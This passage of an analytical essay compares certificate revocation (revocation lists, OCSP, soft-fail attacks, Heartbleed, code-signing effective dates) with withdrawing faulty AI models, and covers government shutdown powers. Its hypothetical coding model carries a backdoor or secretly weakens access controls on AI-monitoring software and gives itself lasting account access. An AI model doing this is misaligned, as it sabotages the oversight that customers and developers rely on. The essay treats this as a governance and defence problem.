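This is lower than the cost of taking both offline only if *s* is below 30%. At *s* = 50%, moving customers to coder-2 costs $0.55 million a day, more than leaving coder-3 online. Two versions that share most of their training data could easily have an *s* above 30%, so the developer should test the substitute for the same fault before recommending it.

In O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical scenario about hijacked computing power, the developer refuses to restore any earlier model until it knows whether that model would behave the same way. It also cancels its plans to fine-tune the faulty model and warns other developers. A model from another company is less likely to have the same fault, but customers would have to adapt their software and check that the new model works well enough. Customers who can't tolerate a long interruption should do that work in advance.

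### The export-control letter

Most shutdowns will be the developer's own decision, but in June the US government forced one using export law, which normally controls what companies send abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation, and the bureau had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

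The order covered foreigners inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports", under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Citizens and lawful permanent residents are exempt.

The main legal objection is that someone who uses a hosted model never receives the technology. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or source code. The bureau stated in 2016 guidance that potential access to technology is not by itself a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

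The government could reply that distillation lets a foreign company copy much of a model's capability from its answers. But the same essay points out that skilled people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule still exempts finished programs. Rozenshtein also considers the argument that some answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain the information needed to build a cyberweapon. This could justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking every answer only if the model's safeguards were inadequate, which was the point in dispute.

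The letter also relied on a provision about military intelligence users from particular countries, including Russia and China, but the ban applied to all foreigners. A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenged the order, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to the procedure, complaining that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the government's willingness to remove the best American models from foreign use "arbitrarily and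 abruptly" undermined its plan to export AI.

Customers who fear another such order may prefer models that nobody can switch off. The day after the suspension, the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders, according to Lawfare. The order didn't cause the release, which Z.ai must have prepared earlier, but it gave customers a reason to choose such a model.

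Speed is the best argument for the letter. A court case or a new regulation could take months, and a dangerous model might do enormous harm in that time. But even if the order was legal, export law is poorly suited to backdoors and misalignment. It restricts access by foreigners, and the June order became a complete shutdown only because Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality. A company that could verify it would have kept serving Americans, who would be just as exposed to a backdoor. Such orders will therefore achieve less as developers get better at identifying their users.

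The June letter appears to be the only US order so far to have taken a deployed model offline. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process for showing the government new models before release. The Center for American Progress argued in August that this makes the process voluntary in name only. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published its framework by mid-October. A further export rule followed on November 15, but it controls the remote use of advanced chips and servers, not of models (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

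### Powers in Europe and the US states

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its supply, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider and can make any resulting commitments legally binding. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine providers that refuse such a request. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

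Unlike the June order, the European power does not depend on a user's nationality, and it can apply to a model that is dangerous to everyone. It is probably slower, since the Commission has to establish that a measure is necessary and appropriate. It also covers only the European market, so a provider could comply by withdrawing the model there while customers elsewhere kept using it.

American states have so far relied on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours. Neither law gives officials a general power to order a model's withdrawal. Reports can still help, because a regulator in one place may learn of a fault that a regulator elsewhere has the power to act on.

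California may go further. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules and revived the idea of a "kill switch" from a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). On November 18 he released recommendations that included a kill switch (LAist, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026), but they are not law.

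A draft federal bill would let one federal court in Washington suspend an AI model for an initial 45 days, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026). Under the draft, last edited on September 29, outside experts would evaluate the most powerful models every 180 days, and states could no longer impose their own rules on incident reporting and evaluation. A social media post citing Politico Pro attributes the draft to Anthropic, but the text doesn't name the company and has no sponsor in Congress.

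A time-limited court order would answer several objections to the June letter, because the government would have to present evidence and the suspension would expire by default. But the draft allows such orders only for models on the verge of causing mass harm. The hypothetical coding model might have put vulnerabilities into hundreds of products without meeting that standard, and its developer would still decide whether to switch it off.

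## Why revoked certificates went on being trusted

A certificate authority can't switch off a certificate the way a provider can switch off a hosted model. A website keeps its certificate on its own server and sends it to every browser that connects, and the file doesn't change when the authority revokes it. The authority can only publish the revocation and rely on browsers to retrieve it, and for many years browsers often failed to do so.

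The most urgent reason to revoke a website's certificate is that someone may have stolen the matching private key. The certificate is public, so anyone with the key can run a fake copy of the site that browsers accept as genuine. They can do this until the certificate expires or browsers start rejecting it.

### Lists and live queries

Certificate authorities traditionally announce revocations in a *certificate revocation list*, or CRL. This is a signed, regularly published list of the serial numbers of revoked certificates that have not yet expired. To check a certificate, a browser downloads the list from the web address given in the certificate, verifies the authority's signature, makes sure the list is still current and looks for the certificate's serial number.

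Such a list can be badly out of date. *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), by Geoff Huston of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, gives an example from Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority. Let's Encrypt issued one list early on April 22, 2026, that was valid until May 1. If a browser downloaded it that morning and a certificate was revoked an hour later, the browser could keep accepting that certificate for almost nine days. Let's Encrypt published a newer list the next day, but a browser didn't have to fetch it while its copy of the old one was still valid.

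The lists are also large. Huston's example has 1,562 entries, although a browser needs to look up only one certificate. According to Mozilla's *CRLite*, which describes Firefox's current system, the authorities publish about 3,000 lists totaling 300 MB.

Revocation lists grow fastest in an emergency. In 2014, a bug called Heartbleed exposed the private keys of many websites, and owners revoked certificates in large numbers. *Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (Dumitraș) reports that some lists became about a hundred times longer and became unavailable under the traffic. *Clubcards for the WebPKI* (Schanck, 2025) recounts an estimate by the internet company Cloudflare that the revocations added $400,000 a month to one certificate authority's bandwidth bill. Browsers generally avoided downloading the lists when connecting to a site because it took too long.

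The *Online Certificate Status Protocol* (OCSP) solved the size problem by letting a browser query the authority about a single certificate. The browser sends the certificate's serial number, and the authority returns a signed reply of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The reply may be out of date, because authorities generally take it from their current revocation list. One reply that Huston reproduces was valid for seven days.

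These queries also slowed browsing. In 2012, a successful query took about 300 milliseconds at the median and nearly a second on average, according to *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post by the Google engineer Adam Langley on his blog ImperialViolet. Each query also compromised privacy by revealing to the authority which site someone at a particular internet address was visiting. The authority had to answer every query, and at its peak in 2025, Let's Encrypt received about 340 billion a month, according to *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025).

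### The soft-fail attack

When the browser gets no reply, it can either refuse to connect (hard-fail) or carry on as if the certificate were good (soft-fail).

Browsers used soft-fail because hard-fail would often have blocked honest sites. Hotel Wi-Fi, for example, may block all traffic except its login page. If that page has a certificate, a hard-fail browser could not check the certificate's status and so could never open the page. An authority's servers can also go down. *Is the web ready for OCSP Must-Staple?* (Chung, 2019) reports that 36.8% of the servers answering OCSP queries had at least one outage during the study, typically lasting a few hours. Under hard-fail, such an outage could have made every site that relied on the server unreachable, and an attacker could have taken all those sites offline by disabling that one server.

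Suppose a thief has stolen the private key of a bank's website and controls the Wi-Fi in a café. The bank has already revoked the certificate. When a customer in the café opens the bank's website, the thief intercepts the connection, presents the bank's real certificate and uses the stolen key to prove ownership of it. The browser sends a query to the certificate authority to check whether the certificate has been revoked, but the query travels unencrypted over the same Wi-Fi, and the thief blocks it. After a short wait without a reply, the browser displays the fake site as genuine.

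The check would have caught the thief only if he could intercept the customer's connection to the bank but not the revocation query. In the café he can intercept both, so the check never works against him. Langley compared soft-fail checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". They may work 99% of the time, but an attacker can choose when they fail, so the useful measure is how often they work during an attack.

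A thief who doesn't control the victim's network can't block queries to the authority, but he might trick the company that manages the bank's domain name into directing all its visitors to his server. ImperialViolet (2014) explains how he can still avoid detection. Before the bank revokes the certificate, he saves a "good" reply from the authority, and his server then sends this reply along with the certificate. Browsers accept the reply until it expires, and by then the bank will usually have noticed the hijacking anyway.

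### Stapling and must-staple

The thief's trick uses a feature called *stapling*, in which the website's server fetches the status reply for its own certificate and attaches it when a browser connects. The server can't forge the reply because the authority has signed and dated it. The browser doesn't have to query the authority, so pages load faster and the authority doesn't learn who is visiting the site. The authority also answers far fewer queries, since one reply can serve all of a site's visitors for several days.

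Stapling did little to stop thieves, however, because the café thief's server could leave out the reply. Many legitimate servers also left it out, so browsers couldn't treat its absence as a sign of an attack.

The *must-staple* flag was meant to close this gap. A website could ask the authority to include the flag in its certificate, and browsers would then refuse to connect unless the server attached a valid reply. A thief couldn't remove the flag without invalidating the authority's signature. He could still use a saved "good" reply, but only for a few days. Must-staple therefore gave sites that wanted it the security of hard-fail, without imposing it on everyone else.

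The OCSP Must-Staple flag tells browsers to reject a certificate unless the web server sends recent proof that it hasn't been revoked. The flag failed because browsers and web servers didn't support it properly. Chung found that Firefox was the only major browser that enforced it. Apache and Nginx, two popular web server programs, didn't fetch this proof in advance, which delayed connections. In *Feature request*, an online discussion about adding the flag to Chrome, a developer replied that it wasn't fundamentally flawed but that "our experience and user metrics" showed it wasn't ready.

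Chung, Lok and colleagues (2018), whose study *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?* produced these figures, nevertheless considered much wider use achievable. But site owners had little reason to turn the flag on. It protected only Firefox users, who would be unable to reach the site if its server failed to get a fresh reply. Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates with the flag in May 2025. Aas (2024), in *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*, blames the lack of browser support and the risk of downtime from the way popular web servers handled stapling.

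### What website owners did after Heartbleed

A system for announcing revocations, however good, can't help when nobody revokes the certificate. This happened often after Heartbleed, a bug in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL that became public on April 7, 2014. The bug let anyone read up to 64 KB of a server's memory at a time without leaving a trace in OpenSSL's logs, and that memory sometimes contained the private key. Every affected site therefore needed to install the corrected software, get a new certificate with a new key, and revoke the old certificate.

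Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, measured how many websites replaced and revoked their certificates after the bug. They took 628,692 valid certificates, all belonging to the million most popular websites, from roughly weekly scans of the internet between October 2013 and April 2014. Many servers had already installed the fix, so the researchers identified those that had been vulnerable earlier by looking for servers that supported the feature containing the bug but lacked another feature found in a rival library. This method identified 98.1% of the servers that another team had found while they were still vulnerable. The researchers then checked the certificates against the certificate authorities' revocation lists.

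The researchers found 107,712 certificates whose keys attackers could have stolen. Three weeks after the bug was announced, 73.3% of these certificates had not been replaced and over 87% had not been revoked. Dumitraș, one of the researchers, notes that attackers began trying to exploit the bug just 21.5 hours after it became public.

When owners replaced a certificate because of Heartbleed, they failed to revoke the old one 60% of the time. Replacement alone gives no protection against someone who has the old key, because browsers will still accept the old certificate. In 4.1% of cases the new certificate used the old key, so anyone who had stolen that key could impersonate the site with either certificate. The developer of the hypothetical coding model would make a similar mistake if it released a repaired coder-4 but left coder-3 running.

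Old certificates can remain dangerous for a long time. The exposure window runs from the start of a compromise until the last relying party stops trusting the certificate. For Heartbleed, the window could have started in March 2012, when the first vulnerable version of OpenSSL came out. About 20% of the certificates that owners replaced but didn't revoke would remain valid for at least another two years, and some until 2020.

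People caused most of the delays. When the researchers downloaded the revocation lists, 95% were less than a day old, so the certificate authorities could have added new revocations quickly. But revocations dropped every weekend, even right after the announcement. Most of the seven system administrators who answered an informal survey had installed the fix, but many had neither replaced nor revoked their certificates. Some thought this didn't matter because they had fixed the software quickly, although the bug was two years old by then. Seven people are too few to generalise from, but their answers fit the measurements.

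More recent evidence shows no improvement. In *Private Key Leaks in the Wild*, Ferry, Valadon and colleagues (2026) collected 945,560 private keys accidentally published on GitHub and Docker Hub, two sites for sharing software. In September 2025, 2,622 of these keys still matched a valid certificate. The researchers found only 80 revocations, and just three gave a compromised key as the reason. They sent over 4,300 emails to warn the owners, but only 9% of the organisations they contacted replied, and only 36% did even when the researchers were almost certain they had the right company.

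The researchers then contacted the certificate authorities, which accept the leaked key as proof of a compromise. By January 2026, the authorities or owners had revoked 484 of the 2,622 certificates. Another 1,534 had expired, which is one argument for short-lived certificates. Getting a model revoked will usually be harder, because someone who suspects it of a hidden aim has no evidence as conclusive as a leaked key.

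### Lists small enough for every browser

Chrome stopped making live queries in 2012, according to Huston. It mainly uses *CRLSets*, which are lists of revoked certificates that Google compiles and sends to all copies of the browser. To defeat such a list, the café thief would have to block the browser's updates continuously from the moment of revocation, including while the customer is at home or at work, instead of blocking just one query.

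But CRLSets contain only about 1% of revocations, or 35,000 out of four million by Mozilla's count. *CRLSets*, a documentation page from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, confirms that the lists include only a subset and that the process for generating them is not public. In 2012, Langley defended leaving most revocations out on the grounds that the vast majority were administrative, for instance when a site no longer needed a certificate.

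It is hard to tell which revocations are administrative. Mozilla reports that about half come without a reason, and some of these probably involve security problems that the owner didn't want to advertise. The reasons that owners do give are often ambiguous. Even among the revocations that Zhang and colleagues attributed to Heartbleed, only 27.1% included any reason code, and about 1% included the correct one, a compromised key. A browser that tries to pick out the important revocations will therefore miss some.

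Firefox's *CRLite* avoids this problem by including all the revocations that Mozilla can collect. Users download about 300 kB a day, half as much as for Chrome's lists, and the browser updates its copy every 12 hours. It checks certificates on the user's computer, so the check doesn't reveal to anyone else which sites the user visits. Mozilla turned CRLite on for all desktop users in 2025, starting with Firefox 137.

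CRLite saves space by storing a test for revoked certificates instead of their serial numbers. Mozilla builds the test from a list of participating authorities and all the valid and revoked certificates they have issued. The first part of the test is a compact filter that matches every revoked certificate but also some valid ones. Because Mozilla has the full set of certificates, it can run them all through the filter in advance to find these false matches. The second part uses one extra bit of data per match to mark it as revoked or valid.

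Let *r* be the number of revoked certificates and *v* the number of valid ones. If the filter uses *k* bits for each revoked certificate, it will accidentally match about one in 2^*k* of the valid ones. The total size in bits is then roughly

*rk* + *r* + *v*/2^*k*.

In November 2024 there were about 8 million revoked certificates and 900 million valid ones. With *k* = 6, the filter takes 48 million bits and the second part another 22 million, for a total of 8.8 MB. Schanck reduced this to 6.7 MB by dividing the certificates by authority, since some authorities revoke a much larger share of their certificates than others. Firefox doesn't have to download the whole test every day, because small updates cover the changes between full downloads.

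Full revocation lists were too large to send to everyone, and live queries were slow, leaked private information and failed during an attack. CRLite is small and nearly complete, and it needs no live query that a thief could block. The earlier failures were therefore partly an engineering problem that took a long time to solve, which weakens the claim that revocation can't work.

The solution depends on Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which authorities record the certificates they issue. The logs exist mainly to expose fraudulent or mistaken certificates, but they also give Mozilla the set of valid certificates it needs to build the test. A certificate missing from that set could match the filter by accident, so Firefox must treat it as not covered and check it another way. In Schanck's trial, CRLite covered 93% of the certificates users of a test version of Firefox encountered.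 It had no data on 506 of the 2,622 certificates in Ferry and colleagues' study.

A small experiment by Huston shows that even a good system can miss a revocation. In April 2026, he got a certificate from Let's Encrypt and revoked it within hours. After two days, the certificate was on the authority's revocation list, but Firefox, Chrome and Safari all still accepted it. Chrome's lists include few revocations, so its result is unsurprising. Firefox should have rejected the certificate, but Mozilla's data may not yet have covered one so new. APNIC's article doesn't establish the cause, and a test of one certificate can't show how often this happens.

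Live queries are now disappearing. Let's Encrypt closed its OCSP service on August 6, 2025, mainly to protect users' privacy. Google's certificate authority planned to do the same but postponed it to May 1, 2026 because some customers needed more time, according to Google Trust Services' *October 2025* (2025). Without live queries, browsers depend on the revocation lists they download. Huston puts Chrome's share of the browser market at 80%, so most people probably still use a browser that ignores most revocations.

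### Five conditions for working revocation

The history of web certificates suggests that a revocation system has to meet five conditions:

1. Everything that someone might revoke has a unique identifier.
2. A complete register records what exists and what is no longer trustworthy.
3. News of a revocation reaches every relying party, even if an attacker tries to block it.
4. The relying party actually checks before it trusts.
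5. The relying party refuses if the check fails or gives no answer.

Revocation identifies a certificate by its serial number, so it doesn't cover other certificates for the same key. If a site gets a new certificate for a stolen key, the thief can still use the key. Ferry and colleagues found one leaked key that appeared in 4,614 certificates over three years. Certificate authorities now revoke the certificate and ban the key when a leak is proven. Models pose a similar problem because a fine-tuned copy has a new file hash but may contain the same backdoor.

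The register also has to last as long as anyone might rely on what it covers. Certificate authorities can stop reporting a certificate's status once it expires. Korzhitskii (2021) tracked more than a million revoked certificates past their expiry dates in *Revocation Statuses on the Internet*. Within three days of expiry, Let's Encrypt stopped reporting its certificates as revoked. At 13 other authorities, 589 certificates went from "revoked" back to "good". This does little harm on the web because browsers reject expired certificates. Model weights have no expiry date, so a register of revoked models would have to be permanent.

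A hosted model meets all five conditions if the provider runs every copy. The provider names each version, knows where it is running and can refuse every request for a revoked version without first notifying customers. A downloaded model meets only the first condition, and only for exact copies. Nobody has a complete register of the copies and derived models, and the publisher may have no way to contact the people who hold them. Someone could publish a list of revoked models' hashes, but the software that runs the weights would have to check the list and refuse to load a match, and whoever controls the computer can remove that check.

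Certificates have an advantage here because browser users want to avoid fake sites, so they have good reason to let the check run. Many companies that have downloaded a model are in the same position. If the hypothetical coding model has a backdoor, they are its potential victims and would want to know. Software that regularly downloads a small list of revoked models could work about as well for them as CRLite does, at least for unmodified copies. It would still need a rule for computers that can't get updates. A hospital that runs a model offline might reasonably keep using it for a while without a fresh list, but a company that lets a model change its production code should probably stop. No list can help with people who want to keep using the model because of its fault, or who don't care about the fault.

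## The date from which trust is withdrawn

Anyone who revokes a certificate also has to decide when it stopped being trustworthy. For websites this hardly matters, because a browser only has to check whether it can trust the site now. But a computer may run a program years after the publisher signed it, so it has to check whether the signature was valid when it was made. That depends on the effective date, the date from which the revocation applies, which may be well before the revocation was announced.

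The same problem comes up with models. If the developer of the hypothetical coding model learns of the backdoor today, its customers need to know how far back to distrust the code the model wrote.

### Files signed before and after the date

Code-signing certificates usually last one to three years. To keep programs working after that, publishers can have an independent service add a signed timestamp, which proves when they signed a file. Windows normally accepts the file indefinitely if the timestamp falls within the certificate's lifetime. According to *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018), if the certificate is revoked, a timestamped file stays valid only if it was stamped before the revocation's effective date.

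Suppose a company gets a code-signing certificate in January, and a thief steals the key and signs his first malware on May 10. The certificate authority learns of the theft in July. If it makes the revocation effective from July, computers will keep trusting two months of malware. If it chooses January, the malware stops working, but so do four months of legitimate programs. May 10 would be the best date, but the earliest malicious file the authority knows of may be from June 15. If it picks that date, computers will keep trusting everything the thief signed in the previous five weeks.

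Kim and colleagues measured how long authorities took to revoke certificates used to sign malware. They downloaded revocation lists every day from April to September 2017 to see when each certificate appeared, and compared that date with the day antivirus programs first detected malware signed with it. The average delay was 171 days and the median was 38. Under industry rules, authorities had seven days to revoke a certificate after someone alerted them, though in many cases nobody may have alerted them.

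The authorities also set some dates too late. Among 891 certificates with an effective revocation date after the day of issue, Kim and colleagues found 45 with a date later than the first known malware, which left 250 malicious files valid. (A summary table in the same paper gives 62 certificates and 402 files.) The longest delay was 1,019 days. In a larger sample of 5,410 revoked certificates, 132 had an effective revocation date after the certificate's expiry, so the revocation had no effect on timestamped files.

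In February 2026, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues presented a much larger study, *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, which examined 3.2 million signed malicious files and found similar problems. Of 1,354 revoked certificates that had signed timestamped samples, 322 (24%) had an effective date that was too late, which left 2,792 malicious files valid. Kim and colleagues' sample included revoked certificates with no known malware, so this result doesn't mean that authorities have become more careless since 2018. A small 2017 study that looked only at abused certificates found wrong dates on seven of 27 (26%).

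Most abused certificates never get an effective date. Authorities had revoked only 18% of the 11,797 certificates that had signed malware, and it is too late to revoke many of the others. Windows accepts a revocation list only if it is signed by the same intermediate certificate that issued the revoked one. Once that intermediate certificate expires, the authority may have to destroy its key, and it can then no longer sign a revocation that Windows will accept. Zhao and colleagues call the certificates left in this state "ghost certificates" and found that 3,789 of the 9,725 unrevoked certificates (39%) met the conditions. One of them had signed more than 60 legitimate programs before someone used it to sign malware linked to the hacking group APT27. The authority confirmed that it could not revoke the certificate, and Windows still accepts other malware signed with it.

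Some of the ghost certificates came from authorities that have closed. AI developers can close too, while people keep using their models and the code those models wrote. Someone else would need the power to revoke a model after its developer closes.

### Hard revocation

*Certified PUP* (Kotzias, Matic and colleagues, 2015) proposed that authorities sometimes set a revocation's effective date to the day they issued the certificate. This *hard revocation* invalidates everything signed with the certificate. A *soft revocation* takes effect from a later date and spares files signed before then.

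The right choice depends on who the attacker is. If a thief stole the key from an honest company, the files signed before the theft are safe and a soft revocation is enough. But some criminals get certificates in their own name or under a false identity. They can sign and timestamp a large stock of malware before releasing any of it, so all of it predates the authority's discovery. A hard revocation does no harm in this case because there are no honest files to protect. Authorities seem to have accepted this argument. Zhao and colleagues found that authorities had used hard revocation for over 96% of the revoked certificates that criminals had obtained with stolen or invented identities.

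If a key is stolen, a hard revocation can force a company that has signed its products with one certificate for two years to sign them all again and get every customer to install the new copies. Even a perfectly dated soft revocation breaks some legitimate programs, because the owner often doesn't notice the theft and keeps signing with the same certificate. In Zhao and colleagues' data, 78% of stolen certificates were used to sign harmless files after the theft.

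Criminals can also exploit the distinction between hard and soft revocation. Kotzias and colleagues point out that a malicious owner could report his own key as stolen to get a soft revocation, which would keep the signatures on his existing malware valid. They suggest tracking owners' reputations across revocations. A hard revocation also hides how long the authority took to notice the problem, because the only date on the revocation list is the day the certificate was issued.

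### Dating the fault in a model

For a model, a date alone may not separate good work from bad. Consider an output that the model produced at time *t* in response to an input *x*. The output is suspect if

*t* ≥ *t*₀ and *x* is in *C*,

where *t*₀ is the effective date and *C* is the set of inputs that may bring out the fault. Code signing uses only the first condition.

Suppose an attacker tampers with the coding model's weights on a known day, or poisons an update that the developer released on a known day. Everything the model produced after that day is suspect, whatever the input, until someone works out what the attacker changed, but its earlier output is as trustworthy as it ever was. If the developer released the update gradually, the date *t*₀ differs between customers. The actions the model took need checking as well as the code it wrote. If it created an account on Wednesday, restoring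 the old weights the following Monday doesn't remove that account.

When the developer doesn't know which day the model was compromised, it has to decide how far back to withdraw trust. Suppose it compares the hash of the weights every Monday, and this Monday the hash has changed. The attack is equally likely to have happened at the start of any of the past seven days. Rechecking a day's code costs $20,000, and leaving a day's code from the tampered model unchecked would cause $1 million of harm. Rechecking a day's code is worthwhile if the chance that the model was compromised by that day is above 2%. Even on the first of the seven days the chance was 14%, so customers should recheck the whole week. If the harm were only $100,000, the threshold would be 20% and they could skip the first day.

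A backdoor planted in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, is already present when the model is released. The effective date is therefore the day the developer released the first version trained on the poisoned data, as in a hard revocation. Starting from the first known attack would be a mistake, because earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed. *C* may still be very small. If the trigger is a known phrase, customers can concentrate on the code the model wrote and the actions it took when its input contained that phrase. The rest of its work is suspect only because there might be a second trigger. If researchers have shown that a backdoor exists but can't find the trigger, *C* contains every input and all the model's work is suspect.

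A misaligned aim is harder to delimit when it has been noticed in only one setting. Suppose the coding model weakens access controls whenever it works on software for monitoring AI systems, and seems to behave well otherwise. Testing older versions may show when this began, but nobody knows where *C* ends. It might include all security software, or any project whose documentation mentions AI. The boundary can be strange, as it was for the version of GPT-4o that gave harmful answers to people bored on a fishing trip but not on a road trip.

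All of the model's work on monitoring software is suspect here, and customers should also check random samples from similar projects. If 300 files from one type of project are all clean, the fault probably affects fewer than 1% of files of that type. If some are bad, *C* has to grow. Sampling is less reassuring for actions than for code, because the model might need only one action, such as giving itself permanent access to an account, to serve its aim.

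### Calculating the exposure window

The exposure window is the sum of three periods:

*W* = *D* + *R* + *L*.

*D* is the time from the start of the compromise to its detection, *R* is the time from detection to the decision to revoke, and *L* is the time from that decision to when the last relying party acts on it.

Zhao and colleagues found that malware signed with a stolen code-signing key was first detected an average of 66 days after it was signed. Kim and colleagues found that the revocation was published an average of 171 days after detection. A computer may then rely on an old revocation list for up to ten days.

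Suppose the coding model's backdoor was introduced in coder-3 and a researcher reports it 90 days after release. The developer takes three days to confirm the report and switches coder-3 off on the day it confirms it. A reseller that runs its own copy takes another two weeks to switch it off.

| Days | Stolen signing key | coder-3, developer's servers | coder-3, reseller's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
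| Start to detection (*D*) | 66 | 90 | 90 |
| Detection to decision (*R*) | 171 | 3 | 3 |
| Decision to last relying party (*L*) | 10 | 0 | 14 |
| Exposure window (*W*) | 247 | 93 | 107 |

The 247-day total is rough because it combines averages from different samples and years. Using the median delay of 38 days instead of the 171-day average would reduce it to 114. The real window is probably longer, since the thief may have held the key for a while before signing anything. The 171-day average also leaves out the majority of certificates, which authorities never revoked and for which the window is still open.

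For a hosted model, nearly all of the window passes before anyone notices the fault. Halving the developer's decision time would save a day and a half, while halving the time to detection would save 45 days. The developer would therefore gain much more from better testing and monitoring than from a faster shutdown. For a signing key, by contrast, the slowest step came after antivirus programs had already detected the malware.

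The table also covers only trust in the model itself. If a customer takes 60 days after the shutdown to find and replace the vulnerable code, the window for that code is 153 days. For downloaded copies, *L* may have no limit.

### Authorities too big to revoke

Revoking a certificate authority that is known to have failed can do too much damage, because browsers would reject every certificate it has issued. *PKI Safety Net (PKISN)* (Szalachowski, Chuat and Perrig, 2016) reports that a single GoDaddy key had signed 26% of all valid web certificates in March 2013. Revoking it would have cut users off from about a quarter of encrypted websites. After attackers broke into two other authorities, DigiNotar and Comodo, browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, which went bankrupt, but the much larger Comodo kept its certificate.

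PKISN, a proposed system for revoking a certificate authority's key, would give the revocation an effective date. Every certificate has to appear in a public log before browsers accept it, and the log records when it was added. A thief with the authority's key can write a false date into a certificate, but he can't backdate its entry in the log. When the authority discovers the theft, it looks for the first certificate in the log that it did not issue. It then uses a second key, which it keeps offline, to revoke the stolen key from the time that certificate was logged. Browsers continue to accept certificates logged before that time and reject later ones. They also ignore any revocations the thief made with the stolen key.

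Setting this date requires someone to find the first bad entry in a log. A certificate authority can do so because it knows which certificates it issued. A model's developer could keep a similar log of outputs, but the faulty model produced every entry, and a subtle, deliberate vulnerability looks much like an honest mistake. The log would help only after someone had found out what to look for.

Browser makers have since used dates to phase out two large certificate authorities. In January 2017, a public post drew attention to questionable certificates from Symantec. According to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), Symantec had let other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known about security deficiencies there for some time. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* lists the steps that followed. Chrome first refused Symantec certificates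 issued after December 1, 2017. The next version refused those from before June 2016, which were the most at risk, and in October 2018 Chrome began to refuse the rest. Google (2018) explained that companies could postpone the change on their own computers until January 1, 2019. The final step began 21 months after the public post.

Browsers treated the certificate authority Entrust more gently. In June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would refuse new Entrust certificates from later that year but accept older ones until they expired. In September it moved the cut-off to November 11. Apple chose November 15 and Mozilla November 30, according to DigiCert, a competitor of Entrust. The browsers take a certificate's date from the public logs, much as PKISN would.

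Neither authority's key had been stolen. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures at Entrust and its broken promises to improve. Most of the existing certificates were probably sound, so leaving them in place for a while was a reasonable risk. Google pointed out that website owners could put off the change by getting a new Entrust certificate just before the deadline. A thief with Entrust's key could also have used those months to issue new certificates.

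### Does phased withdrawal suit a misaligned model?

Refusing new certificates before old ones caused little disruption because websites could keep using the old ones. The equivalent for a model is to accept no new work from it while leaving its earlier work in place until someone has checked it. But customers need the model for new work, so this would shut it down completely for them.

A notice period instead sets the date in the future. The model keeps writing code and taking actions for another few weeks, any of which may serve the wrong aim. In the earlier example, a fault with a 5% probability of being real caused expected harm of $0.5 million a day, so two weeks' notice would cost $7 million. Once the developer has confirmed the fault, the same notice would cost $140 million. Notice is worthwhile only if it saves customers more than that. Notice also gives anyone who knows a backdoor's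 trigger a reason to use it before the deadline.

Withdrawing trust in phases makes more sense for mild faults, such as flattery, and for the model's past work. Chrome dealt with Symantec's riskiest certificates before the rest, and customers could likewise deal first with code that handles passwords or payments. A developer could also withdraw the model from some uses earlier than others. For example, it could immediately stop the model from acting in customers' accounts but let people use it for two more weeks to explain existing code, as long as the fault doesn't affect its explanations.

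In September 2025, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes this as one of the changes that angered GPT-4o users.

### Users who depend on a model

The protests over GPT-4o show how hard it can be to withdraw a popular model. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, after 451 days as the default model. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying customers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had botched the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). VentureBeat reported that he also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. OpenAI retired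 GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the protest. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work, and 27% expressed an emotional attachment to it. One user had relied on it as a creative partner and called its sudden loss "a huge blow to business". In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), another collection of comments, a Japanese user compared the model to a friend and said they had cried all morning.

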